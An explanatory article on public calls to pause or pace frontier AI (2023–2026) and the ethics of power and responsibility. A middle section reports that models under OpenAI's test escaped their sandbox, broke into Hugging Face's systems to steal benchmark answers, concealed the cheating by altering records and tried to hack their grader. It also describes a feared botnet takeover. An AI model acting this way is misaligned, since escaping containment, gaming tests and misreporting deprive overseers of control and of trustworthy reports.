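# Restraint in Developing Transformative AI and Proposals to Tie Power to Responsibility

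## What do calls for restraint in AI development ask for?

Calls for restraint in AI development are public appeals to build AI more slowly, or to hold back its most powerful forms until their makers can show that they are safe. The first to attract wide notice dates from March 2023, and by September 2026 the chief executives of several leading AI companies had made or endorsed such appeals. The calls differ considerably in what they would require and of whom, though press reports often describe them all as demands for a "pause". The strongest would prohibit anyone from developing a certain kind of AI until two conditions were met. The weakest would not slow anyone down for now, and would only have governments prepare the means to slow development later.

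In this debate, restraint means any deliberate decision not to build or release AI as fast as possible. A pause temporarily stops increases in what AI systems can do. Pacing, a milder form of restraint, lets development continue at a rate that safety work can keep up with.

### Basic concepts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. They include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Engineers train a model by running it over very large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Few organisations can afford that much, so compute is an obvious thing for governments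 to track.

A system's capability is what it can do, whether or not it does it safely. Many current systems work as agents, which carry out long chains of steps on a computer to reach a given goal, with little supervision and sometimes in large groups. Transformative AI would be capable enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The public calls for restraint mostly use other terms for what they warn about, such as "superintelligence" or "the frontier".

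Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from that intention. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that misalignment may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or capability. A model can therefore pass its tests and still cause problems later.

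Recursive self-improvement refers to AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, while Nolan uses it for systems that take over meaningful parts of that work. By Anthropic's definition it has not happened, but by Nolan's it is arguably under way. Some of the disagreement over the recent calls stems from this difference.

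### A prohibition until conditions are met

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

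The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it more loosely as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The institute's definition would cover a system only slightly better than the best people at most tasks, so the prohibition would apply earlier than Bloomberg's readers might suppose.

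The signatories were an unusually varied group that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the 2023 call for a temporary pause. The sentence they signed supports both readings. It sets no time limit, which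 makes it stronger than a pause, but it applies only to superintelligence, and the institute presented it as compatible with rapid work on AI tools for health, energy and education.

The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition, or who would certify that scientists had reached a consensus or that the public had agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders has since pressed for a ban in the US Congress. The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed on the basis of the second figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That claim goes further than the poll, since a person may reject unregulated development without objecting to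 a race, or may have no opinion.

### The six-month pause of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had also organised an earlier and better-known call, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

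The signatories named in The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, Russell and Stability AI co-founder Emad Mostaque. The number of signatories eventually reached 31,810.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for laboratories and outside experts to spend a six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, under independent audit, that would make any system built to them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It did not call for a halt to AI research in general. Meanwhile, developers were to help governments set up new regulators, track large pools of compute, and establish liability for harm. The letter also cited OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and said that point had arrived.

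The letter called for a pause of at least six months but gave no test for whether the pause had achieved its purpose. No frontier company announced a pause. Some who now favour restraint still think the proposal was premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to the letter's research plan, but a weaker one to its proposals for regulation and liability, since a legislature can create a regulator or a liability rule without a dangerous model to experiment on.

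### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he was persuaded by AI's growing role in building AI and by a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

The most detailed public evidence on how much AI contributes to AI development is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post of 4 June 2026 which gives internal company figures. In May 2026 Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic concedes that line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, a figure the company suspects is also somewhat high.

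Models can also reliably complete longer tasks than before. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, models could handle tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, twelve hours. Task length grew eightfold in the second year, doubling every four months.

Anthropic also looked at parts of research other than coding. It gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

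In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

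People still have an advantage in choosing what to work on. Anthropic also tried to measure this. It took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did 64% of the time. Because the sample contains only moments when the human could have chosen better, the results do not establish that models have better research judgement than people, but they do indicate that the models' judgement is improving.

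Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

Some critics dispute this reading. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University argued that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote of a "hype train" among the big AI companies. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, argued that the danger is only theoretical, that nobody has observed it in the real world, and that there is too little training capacity for AI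 to expand its own abilities easily.

Anthropic grants part of this. Its post describes a possible future in which the trends flatten, either because more compute and data do not produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. The company considers this unlikely because none of the trends it measures has flattened yet. It also argues that progress would speed up even if models never acquired good judgement, because each researcher could direct far more work. This second argument seems stronger. The critics have good grounds for doubting that a fully self-building system is close, but the call for preparation does not depend on one, because a large acceleration would strain oversight even if people still chose the goals. However, the best figures come from Anthropic's description of its own product, published days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to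 the public.

The incident at OpenAI was different because it concerned what AI systems had actually done. In July 2026, the company was testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research system on a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring skill. According to Nolan, the models escaped the closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named a second company, Modal Labs, alongside Hugging Face.

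Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. It had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing days later.

The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported in *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026) that more than 1,200 agents took part, divided the work through a message board, and altered records to conceal the cheating. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded them, though nobody had instructed them to do these things.

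The damage was small, as Amodei acknowledges, and nobody was hurt. He is concerned about a future group of agents that is equally misaligned but more capable. He fears that within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, such a group could take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is his personal judgement. The incident itself supports the narrower conclusion that a leading developer lost control of systems during a routine test and was not the first to notice. Amodei adds that milder incidents of the same sort have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

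OpenAI shut down the unreleased model and restricted access to it. Accounts differ on what else it stopped. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported that it had stopped training that one model, while Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a pause in parts of its frontier development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". By early September, the company had released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

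### An option to slow down later

Two of the 2026 calls are for preparation only, without a slowdown. In the June post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or "temporarily pause" frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up. Several headlines misreported this as a call for a pause.

The paper said the option should be used only if all the leading laboratories took part and each had a credible way to show the others that it had slowed down. It cited the Cold War agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, but noted that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic promised to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rival companies whether such an arrangement could work.

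Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Mueller observed that a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in sales to businesses. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable, but a commercial motive would not make the proposed option less useful, and people at competing firms soon backed the request.

On 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face incident became public, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked only that the US government support international work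 on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total has since grown to 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, Clark and Pachocki, as well as Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

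Who signed the open letter matters more than how many did. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a first-day count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the companies' head counts on LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Such head counts include many people who do no research, so the percentages are weak evidence of opinion among the scientists.

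Signing the statement did not require believing that AI should slow down, and the signatories' comments vary widely. Among those at OpenAI, Dean Ball did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Leo Gao compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted to slow the race.

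Critics on the cautious side dislike this breadth. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, said the statement was "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. On the other side, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said that the signatories' companies "could just stop".

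Another open letter, published four days earlier and eventually signed by 235 companies, supported open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that outsiders can find flaws in open models and that a few closed models concentrate risk. OpenAI signed this letter too. A company can hold both positions, but they conflict in practice because it cannot recall parameters it has already published.

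### Slower progress now

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for more than preparation. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, stating publicly that industry leaders were "gambling with our lives". Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models, but made clear that they should keep training them. His definition of pacing requires companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

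He set out three steps, which need not follow in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside safety assessors continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others.
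2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with serious attention to whether anyone could verify compliance.

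Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that step makes a company's conduct visible without slowing development. Slowing development depends on agreement with others. Amodei also argues that democracies should not slow by more than their companies' lead over China, or projects there would pull ahead. He gives no end date for pacing, though he writes that even "an extra year or two" for alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger.

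The table lists the calls from the most to the least demanding.

| Call | Who made it | What they ask, and of whom | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 134,015 signatories, among them Bengio and Hinton | A prohibition on developing superintelligence; no government or company named | On broad scientific consensus about safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
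| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | 31,810 signatories, among them Musk and Bengio | All AI laboratories to stop training systems beyond GPT-4, or governments to impose a moratorium | After six months at the earliest |
| Amodei essay, September 2026 | The chief executive of Anthropic | Slower gains in capability now, by frontier companies with the help of governments | No date; companies take the time to make each model safe, and evaluators confirm it |
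| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier companies | The US government to support international work on tools for pacing | Not applicable, as it involves no slowdown yet |
| Anthropic post, June 2026 | Favaro and Clark | Companies and governments to create an option to slow or pause | Not applicable, though any pause would be temporary |

### How other AI leaders responded

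*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of replies to Amodei's essay, which was published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, Musk quoted it with the comment "Dario is right". Berkowitz presents this as a surprise, saying that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide appeals, although Musk had signed the 2023 letter. At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote of the essay, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct".

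In June Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown, partly because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk's three-word statement of support does not show that Giansiracusa was wrong. Of the three men, only Altman attached a commitment to his support, saying that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. He told *Fortune* that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

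Over the following days Altman explained what he took pacing to mean. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he expected progress to remain rapid but thought that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". He said the slowing would come from precautions such as monitoring and safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company could do this without agreeing to limit its rate of progress, whereas Amodei's second step includes such limits. The two men may have had different policies in mind when they endorsed the same phrase.

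Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed any coordinated slowdown. Semafor reported that he had argued in July that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Meta's chief scientist was signing the employees' statement. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, warned that adversaries would catch up if American companies slowed down. Late on the evening the essay appeared, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to obtain rules that protect them from competitors.

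## Why should greater power bring greater responsibility?

Sacks treated a voluntary slowdown as a test of sincerity. Many supporters of restraint think AI companies also have a duty to hold back, because what they build could affect everyone alive. The best-known modern version of this argument comes from Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

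### Jonas on the reach of technology

Jonas argued that older moral rules dealt with acts whose effects stayed close in place and time, such as keeping a promise or helping a neighbour. They left out the state of the planet and the lives of people centuries away because nobody could do much to affect either. Modern technology greatly extended people's reach, but their ability to predict consequences lagged behind their ability to cause them. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to investigate the distant effects of their actions and to be cautious where they cannot foresee them. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Hans Jonas*, his basic rule is that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

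Jonas's model for this kind of duty was a parent with a newborn. The infant cannot bargain, repay the parent or complain. The parent has a duty simply because the infant is dependent and the parent can help. He thought people alive today stand in a similar relation to future generations, who cannot vote or retaliate. This kind of responsibility does not depend on a contract, and it grows with one side's power over the other.

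Jonas also proposed a rule for uncertainty, which he called the "heuristics of fear". People should deliberately imagine what could go wrong, because they often learn what they value only when they see it threatened. When forecasts conflict and the harm would be irreversible, they should give more weight to the worse forecast. He reasoned that people may risk their own property, and sometimes the interests of others, but that nobody may stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as the Claremont Review of Books quotes him.

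Jonas allowed an exception for lesser stakes. He thought a leader may risk a great deal that belongs to others to prevent a terrible evil, such as the conquest of the country, but not merely to improve a tolerable life. AI developers offer both kinds of reason. Some expect AI to cure diseases and create wealth, which for Jonas would not justify a very large gamble with other people's lives. Others say they must build it before someone worse does, which is closer to the kind of reason he accepted. But he did not accept even that kind of reason for risking the survival of humanity.

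### Joy's case for giving up some research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines, in his April 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large industrial plants, but Joy feared that these newer technologies would require mainly knowledge, so small groups could misuse them. He also feared that some of their products could copy themselves, allowing the effects of one mistake or malicious act to spread without further human effort.

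Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which scientists and governments would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. He thought he had a decision to make too, because his own software might help build the machines he feared.

Joy's remedy, relinquishment, is harder to carry out if he is right that a small group with the necessary knowledge can cause a catastrophe, because nearly everyone would then have to take part. Frontier AI fits his description only in part. Training it takes so much compute that few organisations can do it, so a handful of decisions to abstain could matter a great deal. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the situation is much closer to the one Joy described.

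### Harris and Leo XIV

Critics have accused Jonas of authoritarianism because he suggested that a tyranny might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices needed to avert ecological disaster. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, addressed a similar danger in a TED talk in April 2025. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) describes two directions society could take with AI and argues that both probably end badly.

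Harris called one direction "Let It Rip". Developers publish their models openly, governments deregulate, and every business, laboratory and teenager gets the latest system. The benefits spread widely, but so do fraud, deepfakes, hacking tools and help with dangerous biology. He expected this to lead to chaos. In the other direction, "Lock It Down", governments allow only a few trusted organisations to control powerful AI. This reduces misuse by outsiders but gives a few companies or states unprecedented wealth and means of surveillance. Harris called this outcome dystopia and asked his audience whom they would trust with a million times more power than anyone else has.

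Harris's alternative was a "narrow path" on which power is "matched with responsibility at every level". He named some early steps, including product liability, protection for whistleblowers and limits on manipulative AI companions for children. The talk is more useful as a warning than as a design. Harris identifies a real weakness in proposals that address only one of the two dangers, since a licence that keeps dangerous models from criminals may also entrench the licensed companies. But he did not say whether "matched with responsibility" means that the powerful behave well, that others can punish them when they do not, or that nobody should hold such power at all.

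Pope Leo XIV came closer to doing so in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on artificial intelligence. It quotes Romano Guardini, a Catholic theologian who argued in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that modern people had gained immense power without learning to use it well. Guardini thought the danger lay partly in people's character, since someone can be highly skilled at getting things done without having a settled idea of what they should do.

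In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, delivered at the Vatican, Leo XIV (2026) compared AI with nuclear energy and said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". Public control checks the people who hold the power from outside, so he was not relying on the good character of engineers alone. He also said that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that dominate, exclude or kill people. He added that disarming was "not enough" and that people must also build, choosing carefully how they do it, so he was not asking engineers to stop work.

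### Care, accountability and abstention

People who say that power brings responsibility may mean that the powerful owe more care to those they can affect, that they must answer to someone for what they do, or that they should sometimes not act at all. Writers on AI often switch between these meanings without noticing.

A surgeon's work illustrates the difference. A surgeon must treat the patient with skill and attention, explain a death to a review board that can end the surgeon's career, and sometimes refuse to operate. Meeting one of these duties does not satisfy the others. A surgeon may be conscientious where no review board exists, or may operate recklessly and still submit to every inquiry and accept every penalty. If an operation is too dangerous to attempt, neither diligence nor a review board makes it right to go ahead.

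The claims also need different support. The duty of care follows fairly directly from Jonas's premises, since one party can affect another that cannot protect itself. Accountability requires the further premise that powerful people judge their own conduct poorly, or that those who bear a risk are owed an explanation by those who impose it. Both seem true of AI companies, which have large sums at stake in their own safety decisions. Abstention requires more, namely that no available precaution would reduce the danger to a level that is acceptable to impose on others.

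Accountability for actions that could cause human extinction also has to come before the act. A court can punish a company after a defective car kills someone, but nobody would be left to hold an inquiry after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The company therefore has to explain what it plans to do while others can still refuse. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would provide part of this accountability, because they would see what a company is doing while it is doing it. But the company would face consequences only if somebody could act on their reports.

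The resignation that preceded Amodei's essay included all three claims. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving because neither company was "acting responsibly". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes two of his later, more specific posts. In one, Coxon raised a complaint about accountability, objecting to a private company launching the last stage of AI development from its own Slack, the office messaging service. In the other, he called for abstaining, writing that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

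Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Amodei's version of pacing lets training continue. In the terms used here, Amodei accepted a greater duty of care and some accountability, but rejected a general duty to abstain for now.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

The commonest answer to a demand for abstention is that it would achieve nothing. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. It runs as follows:

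1. If one researcher or company refuses the work, another will do it equally well and equally soon.
2. The refusal therefore makes no difference to what happens.
3. It is not wrong to do work that makes no difference to what happens.

A well-known example makes the argument look strong. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. If only results mattered, George should accept, because the weapons will then be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer was reached too easily, since it treats George's deepest convictions as just another drawback to weigh. But he did not deny that, as far as the weapons were concerned, it would be better for George to take the job.

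The most careful defence of this kind by someone joining an AI company is Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to work on the principles that guide Claude's character, puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He does not think that medical or economic benefits currently justify building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. He adds that people who want to be "part of the action" can also use this argument as a bad excuse.

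A replacement would rarely do the job just as well. Companies would have little reason to compete for researchers if anyone else could do equally good work. Suppose one researcher's work brings a dangerous system forward by ten days and the next candidate's would bring it forward by eight. Resigning then delays the system by only two days, but if a hundred of the best researchers leave, the later replacements are likely to be worse and the delay per person grows.

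A researcher who says that it makes no difference who builds the system cannot also say, as people often do, that it is safer because he is there. His presence makes it safer only if he would do something that his replacement would not, such as reporting a failed test or refusing to release a model. The claim about safety is the better defence, but it demands more of him, because he has to be ready to do those things when they are against his own interests.

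The argument's moral step, that work cannot be wrong if it makes no difference, is also doubtful. In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet together the bandits leave every villager hungry. If each bandit is excused because his share of the harm is too small to notice, nobody is to blame for the villagers' hunger. A similar problem arises when every AI company says that its rivals would have gone ahead anyway.

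Harris also argues that calling the AI race "inevitable" helps make it so, because people who believe it stop looking for alternatives. He prefers "difficult", and notes that no law of physics would produce the technology if nobody wanted it. This is a good reply to fatalism, but it is less useful to a company that has specific evidence that a particular rival will continue.

Carlsmith considers a more technical reply from decision theory, the study of rational choice. If competitors reason alike, each should choose the policy it would want all of them to follow, because its own choice is evidence of what the others will choose. All the companies would then hold back. Carlsmith thinks this fails as an argument for one company to shut down, because some actors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, and their choices do not depend on reasoning like his. He still accepts that no company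 should be free to impose such a risk, and he supports enforceable limits on all of them. The difficulty of agreeing on such limits is a separate problem that concerns incentives more than ethics.

Even if the replaceability argument were sound, it would answer only the demand for abstention. A company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system still has a duty to build its own carefully and to explain itself to the people it puts at risk. People who accept the argument may also be tempted to reverse Jonas's principle. He held that those who have power must be responsible, but this does not imply that those who consider themselves responsible should seek power. Coxon thought that Anthropic had made this mistake, writing that its staff do not trust any rival to behave responsibly and conclude that they "must do it themselves, despite the risk".

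### Resigning and staying

Coxon, who has now left the industry, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that colleagues sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pressing on. By his account, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Common Dreams, citing his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reported that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest.

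He therefore left partly to avoid complicity in a race that he thought could destroy humanity, whether or not his absence would slow it, and partly to influence others. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his appeal to researchers not to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". If one resignation leads to many, the assumption that each person is replaceable becomes less accurate.

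Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but he stayed at the company. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger had already expressed concern in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), where he said that he thought most models at the time were fairly well aligned but that he was very worried about future ones.

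Trying one's best meets a duty of care only if that best is good enough, and by Hubinger's own account Anthropic was not clearly on track to have an adequate plan. A stronger argument for his staying is that he may be able to do good from inside. Carlsmith says a frontier company is unusually well placed to study the newest models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and support regulation, among other things, and he names Hubinger as someone who seems right to work there. He argues that a person may do good inside an institution even if it does harm overall, although anyone who joins should by default expect to strengthen what it already does.

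This defence is vulnerable to self-deception. Readers of Carlsmith's essay asked why someone helping to judge whether a model is safe should own shares that would lose value if it were judged unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected his decisions and that the views of friends and colleagues biased him far more. One reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest is real. He also named circumstances in which he would leave, for example if he could no longer write publicly as he wished. Conditions set in advance are more informative than a general assurance of good intentions because outsiders can check them.

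Leaving and staying may also reinforce each other. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over safety. paddo attributes the difference to the senior colleagues who publicly confirmed what Coxon had said. That guess is plausible, but the Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive interview minutes before the thread appeared. Hubinger's confirmation carried weight because he still worked there and had reasons to keep quiet.

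### Can worst-case reasoning forbid everything?

A well-known difficulty with Jonas's rule about the worse forecast is that almost any action could lead to disaster by some imaginable route, and so could doing nothing. An advanced AI system might escape human control, but a world without one might fail to stop an engineered plague. A rule that considers only the worst outcome would therefore forbid both building the system and not building it.

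Suppose, to use invented numbers, that building a system now carries a 5% chance of extinction, and that waiting ten years carries a 1% chance from other causes. Extinction is the worst outcome in both cases, so a strict worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who also compares the probabilities can see that waiting is safer by four percentage points, and can then ask what would be lost by waiting.

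The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested a narrower rule in 2006, building on the work of John Rawls. He would let people focus on the worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and the riskier options could have outcomes they cannot accept. The feared outcome must also be realistic, which excludes most imaginary disasters.

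Advanced AI meets some of these conditions. Extinction is unacceptable, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. These figures are opinions, as is Hubinger's, but they come from people who know the technology and are too high to dismiss. AI may not meet the condition about gains, because a person with a fatal illness may care a great deal about treatments that AI could bring sooner.

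A defender of Jonas can reply that caution, unlike extinction, is usually reversible. This is a good argument for delay, since a society that waits too long can resume development, although this does not help the people who died in the meantime. It is a weaker argument for Joy's relinquishment, because giving up a field of research for good could also cause a permanent loss. Carlsmith, who wants the world to hold back from superintelligence for now, thinks humanity will eventually need advanced AI or something equally capable to realise its potential.

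### The duty to use power for good

If power creates duties towards people one could harm, it should also create duties towards people one could help. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a person who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable importance ought to do it. His example was saving a child from drowning in a shallow pond. On this view, an AI company that could hasten a cure for cancer and chose not to would have to justify that choice. Jonas's comparison with a parent also supports this conclusion, since a parent must feed the child as well as keep it from danger.

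This is a serious objection to treating restraint as the automatically responsible choice, but how far it applies depends on the system. Drug-discovery tools and many other narrow systems can do much good with little risk to anyone beyond their users, so a duty to help supports building them quickly. Leo XIV praised engineers who work on technologies "capable of alleviating immense suffering", and the Future of Life Institute allowed for such tools in its call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

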